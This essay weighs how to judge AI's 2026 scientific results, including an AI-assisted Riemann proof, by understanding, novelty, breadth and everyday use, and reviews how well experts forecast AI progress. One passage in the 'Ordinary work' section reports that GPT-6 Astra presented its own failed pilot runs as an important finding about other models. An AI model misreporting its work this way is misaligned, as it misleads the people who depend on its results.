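By this account the Riemann proof counts as a discovery, since it filled one of the best-known gaps in mathematics. Duede's two positions are consistent, because someone can discover a result without understanding it, but other people have to understand it before they can build on its ideas. For example, astronomers couldn't learn much from Bell Burnell's bursts until they had an explanation for them.

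### Understanding outside mathematics

A lack of understanding matters more in the empirical sciences, because no formal proof guarantees that the answer is right. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in Nature, describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues. They gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would derive the law of gravity. The model produced a different, incorrect law for each system, so nobody could safely rely on such a model for a system it had not been given.

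*EurekaBench* (2026) measures understanding separately from prediction. AI agents run long series of experiments in fields such as plasma physics and propose mechanisms to explain what they observe. The benchmark scores each mechanism on whether it respects known scientific constraints, how accurately it predicts, and whether it leads to insights or guides future research. The agents predicted better than human scientists but fell far short of them on insight, because they often focused too much on accuracy. This result is better evidence for judging AI by understanding than the Riemann proof is, because it compares people and AI on the same tasks. However, insight is harder to score objectively than accuracy, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

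*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) adds that if AI produces findings faster than scientists can understand and audit them, it may become unclear who is responsible for the resulting claims. That is a reason to want understanding even when the predictions are correct.

### Conceptual novelty

Other critics care more about whether an AI's answer contains a new idea than about whether people can follow it. In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, recalls being a straight-A student who became a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He feared that AI was heading the same way and would give us "a country of yes-men on servers." He points out that when Copernicus proposed that the earth orbits the sun, he contradicted everything a model of his day would have learned in training. Another of his examples is CRISPR,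 a bacterial immune system that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed repurposing to edit genes.

Wolf expected that AI would soon produce a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, but he said this would not count. He wanted AI in mathematics to connect unrelated fields and so open a new area of research. This standard is demanding, and it is slow to apply because it can take years to see whether a new area is fruitful.

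The results of 2026 come closer to it than his essay might suggest, but how close is unclear. According to 张, Mullainathan regards the unit distance disproof as a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it still combined existing ideas. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Zador says he is not a mathematician, and the comparison is only a first impression.

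Some of the conceptual work was also Alpöge's. In his announcement, reproduced in *Re* (Borretti, 2026), he says he directed Claude to combine "two quite different ideas" from a simplified version of the problem. He then guided it to the right analogous situation, and what Claude did from there left him "in awe." His account is too short to show how much of the novelty came from the plan and how much from carrying it out.

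Using existing ideas does not in itself count against AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that many human discoveries connect known facts in a way nobody had recognized. It proposes asking whether an AI system made a real contribution to what people can predict, explain or do. This question is more workable than asking whether an idea is wholly new, because very few ideas are.

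### Could AI have found general relativity?

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a more definite test of novelty. Researchers would train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it came up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity from 1915.

A month earlier, in *LLMs can’t jump*, his colleague Zahavy (2026) had given reasons to expect failure. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws consequences from premises, induction finds general rules in many observations, and abduction invents a hypothesis to explain something puzzling. Einstein had too few observations for induction, and he could not deduce his axioms because they were the premises. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly have worked out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but he calls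 such models "structurally incapable" of coming up with the assumptions. One historical case cannot establish such a general claim, which is a good reason to run the test.

The closest attempt so far is Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. According to 张, Hla wanted to see whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a person in an elevator that later helped Einstein develop general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing plausible period language without understanding how the phenomena were related.

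The failure is striking because the elevator was a large hint. But it is weak evidence about today's best models, because there isn't enough old text to train a model as strong as they are. Talkie, one of the largest models of this kind, learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) published before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Leading modern models learn from many trillions.

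A success would also be hard to trust because later knowledge leaks into the model. Nick Levine and his colleagues built a model that was meant to contain no knowledge from after 1930, yet it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Old documents can have the wrong date, and the software that digitizes them can introduce errors. Telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably solve the problem.

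Researchers can at least test whether later text leaked into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how much each of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 surprises a model. If the training data are clean, events after the cutoff should surprise it more. The models tested did show higher surprise after their cutoffs, but an average over many events cannot rule out that a few pages about relativity got in.

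*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests that researchers could avoid leaks altogether by inventing a world with its own hidden laws and asking AI to find them. The paper adds that if AI passed such tests but still produced no comparable theory of the real world, the obstacle might lie partly in physics, because the remaining theories may be too complex or too hard to test.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* ranks work on an unsolved problem above any test based on rediscovery, provided that researchers record the question, the available information, the system and the human contributions before they know the result. Such a test is difficult to design for conceptual novelty because nobody can specify a new idea in advance, but researchers can specify what the idea would have to explain. Long before 1911, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than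 Newton's theory predicted, and general relativity later explained the difference. A test today could start from a similar anomaly and require an AI to propose a theory that explains it and correctly predicts something else.

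## The case for judging AI by breadth and everyday use

An AI system could prove a famous theorem, or find a theory that explains an anomaly in physics, and still be little help to a biologist or an accountant. Some critics therefore treat a spectacular result as weak evidence about AI in general until the same ability appears in other work. They prefer to judge AI by how many kinds of work it can do and how much people benefit from using it.

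### Marcus and the Deep Blue comparison

Marcus (2026) made this case in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, two days after the Riemann announcement. He calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks many people have misread it. He stresses how much Alpöge guided the work and points out that it relied on resources that a field like medicine lacks, including Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, built over several years. Together they let an AI system start from established theorems and reliably check whether each new step is valid. Marcus expects mathlib to be of little value in biology, business or robotics.

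Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he calls an "absolutely amazing use of brute force" that did not generalize to much else. Mathematicians have used similar comparisons to emphasize the importance of AI results. Buckmaster called OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment," which Scientific American took to mean a sea change in how people think about machine intelligence. Yates suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37," a reference to the move by the program AlphaGo that astonished Go experts in 2016. These views are compatible with Marcus's, because Buckmaster and Yates are describing how such an event affects its own field, while Marcus is asking about its effects outside that field.

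The comparison is misleading in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose system that people also use for writing, programming and research. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) judges a recent Claude model to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, though still well behind people in some important areas. People therefore agree that the system can do other things, but dispute whether it does them anywhere near as well as it does mathematics.

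Marcus's argument about checking is more persuasive than his chess comparison. Formal verification is straightforward in mathematics and difficult almost everywhere else, and he says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on it would help mathematics more than other fields. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, starts from much the same premise, saying the methods should work on anything people can definitely test. He and Marcus disagree mainly about how much valuable work can be tested that way. If their premise is right, AI should do best where checking is quick and easy, and worst where it takes months or depends on taste.

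### Progress as improved abilities

Judging AI by everyday use may also be closer to what scientists themselves mean by progress. Philosophers have defined scientific progress as getting closer to the truth, gaining knowledge, gaining understanding or getting better at solving problems. In *Learning Curves in Orbit*, Stuart and Winters looked for these ideas in interviews with 25 people in space research, from graduate students to project managers. The participants talked about AI as a way to solve specific problems or extend what they could do. Stuart and Winters were surprised that no one directly mentioned the other three kinds of progress.

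One manager recalled responding to a consultant's technical sales pitch about neural networks by asking, "what problem is this solving?" Another had helped develop a tool that uses a phone camera and AI to spot early signs of an eye disorder in astronauts on long missions, and said it had already worked once in space. Stuart and Winters conclude that improving scientific abilities is at least one kind of scientific progress. By that standard, the eye test is progress, and the Riemann proof is progress to the extent that it helps mathematicians do something else.

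The interviews provide only weak support for a general theory. Twenty of the 25 participants worked for the same organization, the quoted conversations date from 2024, and people asked about a tool naturally talk about what it is for. One researcher also warned that AI can dull the imagination of people who have not yet developed their own. Members of a laboratory could therefore become less able to work without AI, even as it makes the laboratory more capable.

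### Where laboratory science gets stuck

Neuroskeptic, a neuroscientist, explains why the method behind the Riemann proof may not suit experimental work. An AI system using Lean can prove small results, called lemmas, on the way to the main theorem. Lean rejects false lemmas, so the system can safely build on each accepted one, however many attempts failed. But experimental scientists can never be fully confident in their data, because a surprising measurement may come from chance or a faulty instrument, and any theory based on it may later prove wrong. Neuroskeptic does expect faster progress in physics, where much of the work is getting the mathematics right, but progress in biology is rarely delayed by the lack of a proof.

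*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest evidence on what AI does for scientists. The team, from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, analyzed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and more than 2,600 specialized AI models. It also surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half use AI every day. On average, they report that it saves them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

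This is evidence that AI is useful for more than proofs. But 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that among scientists who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. He cautions that the team recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates.

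Time saved at a desk may do little for discovery. Suppose a study takes ten months, three for reading, analysis and writing and seven for experiments. If AI did all the desk work instantly, the study would still take seven months, and research would go only about 1.4 times as fast. More generally, if desk work makes up a fraction f of the total time and AI does it s times as fast, the study takes 1 − f + f/s of its former time, which cannot fall below 1 − f however large s becomes. To shorten the study further, AI would have to speed up the experiments too. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

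The backlog of untested hypotheses would grow whether AI suggested good ideas or many poor ones, so its size is not a measure of their quality. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), researchers had AI agents propose mechanisms to explain scientific observations. On the main accuracy score, the best agent scored about 23 points below the reference mechanisms on easy tasks and 32 points below on hard ones. That agent used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since surpassed, so the gap may be smaller now. Still, the result suggests that some of the backlog is not worth testing, in which case faster laboratories would solve only part of the problem.

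Biology also shows that an AI system can be useful without being broad. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and does little else, yet it earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed use specialized models about as much as coding assistants. But biologists' use of general models is growing. They now acknowledge using them almost as much as specialized tools, for tasks such as reviewing literature and writing code, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. People who say they care about "breadth and use" need to decide which matters more to them, because a system like AlphaFold would score very well on use and very badly on breadth.

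### Choosing experiments in AI research

For people like Yudkowsky, who fear that AI will soon improve itself, the most important test is AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of this research, the ability to choose good experiments. They gave each model a fixed problem and let it propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who used the same coding agent but could not use AI to design experiments. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

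Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, needing less than half as much computing time to reach a given score. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only eight tasks, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Claude Fable 5.1 was about 1.7 times as efficient as the best experts, but its confidence interval extends below one, so it may have been less efficient than they were.

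The best models' efficiency, meaning how quickly they reach good results, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only about every 15 months and show no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback, and they chose the research problems themselves. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that AI can outdo experts at the easily tested part of AI research, but it doesn't test whether AI can decide which problems deserve a year of work.

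### Ordinary work

In a round of tests in October 2026, Epoch AI examined whether AI could do the jobs of its own staff. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Evaluators judged the output by the standards that apply to employees. The two best models met 65 percent of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but all 11 tasks counted as failures because an employee would have had to revise or redo the work.

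Some of the errors were errors of judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failed runs as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, included too much information, although it had plenty of examples to follow.

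Newer models did no better by the strictest measure. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in November. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. A draft that meets 82 percent of the criteria can save an employee time, so the standard misses some of AI's usefulness. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that AI masters, the models will keep failing all the remaining ones however much they improve.

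The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, from architecture to video animation. Human evaluators compare AI's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered, and the AI succeeds if its version is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026.

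The model that scored 16.1 percent was Claude Fable 5, which Alpöge used in the same month to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. It still failed about five in six freelance projects, which is the kind of gap Marcus has in mind. But the best success rate on those projects had risen more than sixfold in nine months, while AI was also making rapid progress in mathematics. Chess computers became stronger for decades without getting better at anything else. The Deep Blue comparison therefore matches the gap between AI's performance in mathematics and in other work, but not its improvement in both.

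Mathematical and other abilities have improved together, so a breakthrough in mathematics is some reason to expect newer models to be better at other things. But it is a poor guide to which model is better or by how much. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical benchmarks but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's general index but scored 17 points lower on Epoch's own work.

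### Ability and adoption

Everyday use can understate what a technology can do, because use also depends on price, regulation and habit. Robots are an extreme example. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. But they compete with human labor on cost for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

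Marcus sometimes treats adoption as a measure of ability. In an earlier post, *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, he recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Nine years later, Marcus objects, AI had not replaced a single radiologist that he knew of. This is a fair criticism of Hinton's advice, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI reads scans better than radiologists, since hospitals also have to consider liability and the rest of a radiologist's job. Marcus's remark that the Riemann proof barely moved Anthropic's share price has a similar problem, because investors care about profits, and a theorem may not earn a company much, whatever it shows about the company's models.

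Usefulness also takes a long time to measure. Codreanu and colleagues point out that publications and patents appear well after the work behind them and are an imperfect guide to who used AI. Records of what people type into AI systems are available much sooner. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions with Claude. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji examined more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use.

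Such records show what scientists ask AI to do, but not whether it led to a discovery. In the same study, 98 percent of survey respondents said they expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is a forecast by people who had already chosen to use it. Confirming a discovery can take far longer than a model stays current. If a model from 2026 suggests a promising drug, several newer models will probably have replaced it before the clinical trials end.

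## How reliable experts are about what cannot be done

A solved problem impresses people partly because experts had expected it to stay unsolved. The more reliable such forecasts are, the more remarkable it is when one turns out to be wrong.

### Famous verdicts

In 1962, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, but one who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong."

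The usual example is Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In 1933 he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine." The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first reactor ran in 1942. Rutherford was right about the method he knew, firing particles at nuclei one at a time, which uses far more energy than it releases, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find another.

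Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, made the opposite mistake in 1958, when they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Chess took about four decades. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but whether that result was important is debatable. By a stricter standard of importance, the prediction about a theorem came true only in 2026.

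The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and later in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that success on simple tasks was not a first step toward intelligence, because people rely on intuition and a feel for context that nobody can write down as explicit rules. Dreyfus knew much less about computers than Simon and Newell, but he was right that programs built from such rules would run into trouble. He judged machines in general less well. He lost a game of chess to a program in 1967, and today's language models learn from examples instead of following handwritten rules.

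These stories are a poor guide to how often experts are wrong, because people remember the wrong verdicts and forget the correct ones. When somebody does what an expert called impossible, the expert's words get reported along with the achievement, but a correct verdict produces no event to report. Physicists have been rejecting designs for perpetual motion machines for centuries, and hardly anyone could name one who did. Optimistic forecasts with a deadline have the reverse problem, since they fail on a known date and critics can collect them. The only way to learn how often experts are right is to record their forecasts beforehand, including the dull ones.

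### Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

Such a record exists for the Riemann hypothesis, though it is patchy. Just before the proof, the Metaculus estimate for when it would come was 2035. The estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July, so it moved at least five years closer in about four months and was still some nine years too late. It was also partly out of date because, as Mowshowitz points out, many forecasters on the site do not keep updating their numbers. He assumes that they really expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035 but nowhere near 2026.

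Fewer people answered other questions on the site, and their answers were very different. In November 2025, 21 forecasters on Metaculus expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in December 2059. A group of 61 expected the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved in September 2031. But 182 people who answered Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* put the chance at 58 percent. A median of 2031 implies a chance below 50 percent before 2028, so the two groups disagreed, although they may have answered at different times. The strictest version was Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median answer was December 2035 with 17 responses and June 2035 with 20.

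Tao was more pessimistic than the Metaculus forecasters. Häggström, citing a social media post, writes that Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof. This secondhand report may leave out Tao's qualifications, so it deserves less weight than a recorded forecast. Tao could still turn out to be right that a proof would probably need new mathematics, even if he was mistaken about how soon an AI would supply it.

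AI did no better. The forecaster Peter Wildeford shared an answer in which Claude gave a 0.05 percent chance of a solution within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated." According to Mowshowitz, Claude's biggest mistake was ignoring the possibility that somebody was asking because the problem had already been solved.

The proof then pushed forecasts sharply the other way. Within about a week, a prediction market's odds that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5 percent was too low. The traders probably had little idea of the right number to begin with, since they raised their estimate tenfold in a week.

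### Experts and superforecasters

Larger studies offer a better measure because they cover many questions, including those on which forecasters did well. A 2022 tournament had 169 participants, some of them experts on threats to humanity and others "superforecasters," who had exceptionally accurate records in earlier contests, mostly about geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these concerned AI: one was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the others were about scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

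| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because anyone who believed that language models would improve slowly would have made all four mistakes. The table is therefore better evidence of one large error about the pace of AI than of four separate errors. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about one in 500 for the experts and one in 32,000 for the superforecasters, but these would be the chances of all four outcomes together only if the outcomes were independent.

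The same people were too optimistic about green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, but the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions.

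Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend formula.

In a later project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts from 339 AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent. For 2030, the medians were 20.4 percent for experts and 20.5 percent for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI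 Progress Forecasts*.

Those numbers look far too low now, but the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, noticed that this made a positive result by 2027 almost impossible, since somebody would have had to publish a solution before the end of 2025. He gave it 2 percent. The median expert gave 10 percent, which suggests that many had overlooked the rule or read the question differently. The institute's decision on the Poincaré conjecture came seven years after publication. A similar delay for Navier–Stokes would last until about 2033, and the experts who doubted that AI would solve it by 2030 would then be counted as right.

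Mayland himself put the chance at 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. He estimated that the problems had been around for about a century on average, and mathematicians had solved only one, so he saw history as a reason for caution. He was influenced most by Hassabis's remark in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one, and he decided that his main task was to judge how seriously to take Hassabis. A year and a half from then was the middle of 2026, and a rival company announced its solution that September.

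The panel also underestimated how fast AI would improve on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics questions with known answers. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030. AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

Experts raised their expectations in the spring of 2026, but some of their new forecasts were soon too low as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a forecast of the longest software tasks that a model could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organization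 METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

### Forecasts that were too fast

The boldest optimists also forecast badly. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and none did. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects his forecast, also records Elon Musk's view that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Another forecaster expected a score of 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year, but the best score the article cites is 37.2 percent.

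Most of the forecasts about 2025 in that collection overestimated AI, but the article warns of a selection effect, because people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect striking progress. The same problem affects the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the "loudest" public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five and marked four as missed, including Hinton's about radiologists. The exception was the prediction about the Olympiad gold medal. These results give a fair idea of how much to trust loud predictions, but quieter optimists may have done better.

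Some pessimists were right. On Metaculus, 73 people answered clearthis and Caracoa's question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline of July 2025, and they put the chance at 1 percent. Marcus correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would solve more than four of a set of tasks he had agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. But those correct forecasts for 2025 were no guide to the following year. McLau's forecast failed, and a different kind of system solved a Millennium problem about eight months after his deadline.

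The size of an error matters as well as its direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own scenario, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted, and by July they had raised this estimate to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, a development they expected in 12 months would take about 18. They overestimated the speed of progress, but by much less than many other forecasters underestimated it.

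### Knowledge of mathematics and knowledge of AI

Todd finds that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He writes that a reader would have done "pretty well" by assuming that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and progress was unusually fast in the period he scores, which favors optimists. But he also reports his own misses, including his estimate of a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a problem of this kind by the end of 2027.

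Working in AI did not by itself make people good at forecasting AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer, Todd reports, was about 2054. AI did it in less than two years instead of 29. The question is an extreme case, and people cite it now because the answer was so far off. A fairer test is a 2016 survey that asked 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that they had judged progress "just right."

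Comparisons between experts and skilled generalists also conflict. AI experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which experts underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did. In the first contest, from 2021, forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 percent on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. It scored about 50 percent. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

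Following recent AI progress closely seems to help people forecast it. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for 2025, most of them from early-career AI professionals. The median forecast for the year-end FrontierMath score was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and many knew that OpenAI's o3 had just raised the score from 2 percent to 24 percent. They also overestimated scores on one coding benchmark and expected leading AI companies to earn about half what they did. Those who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast no better than the rest. So a person's general view of AI's future mattered less than having up-to-date figures.

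Todd's account of his mistakes supports this. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often predicted a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the new one. But extending a trend is easiest for a benchmark with many questions, where scores rise gradually. A single famous problem has no such trend because it is either solved or unsolved. Todd also doubted that success on questions with known answers would lead so quickly to new insights, and many mathematicians shared that doubt.

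Thomas Bloom runs a website about the problems Erdős left behind. In early 2026, when AI had just solved one of them, he had not seen AI generate ideas that people could not, and said he "would be surprised if that happened anytime soon," Metz reports in *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can*. A few months later, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. It is hard to say whether this proved him wrong, because an AI can solve a problem that had defeated people without having an idea that people could not have had, and the companion paper that Bloom helped to write traces the crucial ideas to earlier human work.

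Other mathematicians changed their expectations as results came in. After the first round of First Proof in February, Litt said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that "the performance was higher than I expected." He had earlier bet against AI writing top-quality papers in number theory within five years. He still had good reason for caution, because the models had produced thousands of pages of "garbage" along with the correct proofs. The best public models had solved two of the ten problems in the organizers' own tests, while OpenAI's and Google's entries together solved as many as eight. A mathematician who used only public models would have underestimated what the companies could do.

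In May, Gowers correctly predicted the direction of AI progress in mathematics. In the paper by Alon and colleagues, he bet that this progress was not about to plateau, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than expected. He considered the objection that AI might succeed only where a few good hints are enough to lead to a proof. He answered that people also find it very difficult to discover proofs that need a long series of hints, so AI could be hard to compete with even if it never found them. Gowers knew a great deal about mathematics, but he based his forecast on comparing AI with human mathematicians rather than on how hard any particular problem was.

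Current knowledge of AI is therefore more useful than knowledge of mathematics for predicting when AI will solve a problem. The advantage is modest, and people who choose their experts after the results are known will exaggerate it. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted progress of this kind in July 2025, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy." Schmidt and Hassabis now look prescient, but so many technology executives made optimistic forecasts that some were bound to come true.

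### What an expert's "impossible" is worth

Mathematicians remain much better placed to judge whether a problem is difficult for known methods. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives some idea of how well such judgments predict what AI can solve. A person's solution to any of its 68 open problems would merit a paper in a leading journal. AI systems tried the problems on a budget of $300 each, and a computer checked every solution. Only the newest model solved any, at a rate of about 3 percent, and 63 of the 68 problems were still open when the paper appeared in September.

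Stories about Rutherford leave out results like this one, in which nearly all the problems that the experts had considered hard stayed unsolved. But $300 buys only a small attempt. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort reportedly used as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). An expensive attempt may solve a problem that a cheap one left unsolved, so experts who do not know how much a company is willing to spend cannot easily predict which problems will be solved.

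When an expert calls a problem impossible, the claim is most useful if the expert means that known methods have failed and explains why. It is still somewhat useful as a forecast for the next year or so, because most hard problems will stay open that long. It is of very little use as a forecast for several decades, because methods, budgets and AI systems can all change many times in that period. An expert who predicts that a problem with no known route to a solution will be solved in 2050 is mostly expressing how hard it looks today.

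The survey *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports recent results but declines to predict new ones, because any prediction "would be out of date before the ink dried," as happened with its author's earlier reviews. Other mathematicians still make forecasts. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) relays the view of several that the big AI companies will soon give up on mathematics and turn to something else, but mathematicians have no special expertise in predicting what businesses will do. The paper considers First Proof the most complete picture of AI's ability in research mathematics, but notes that it has not been running long enough to extrapolate from.

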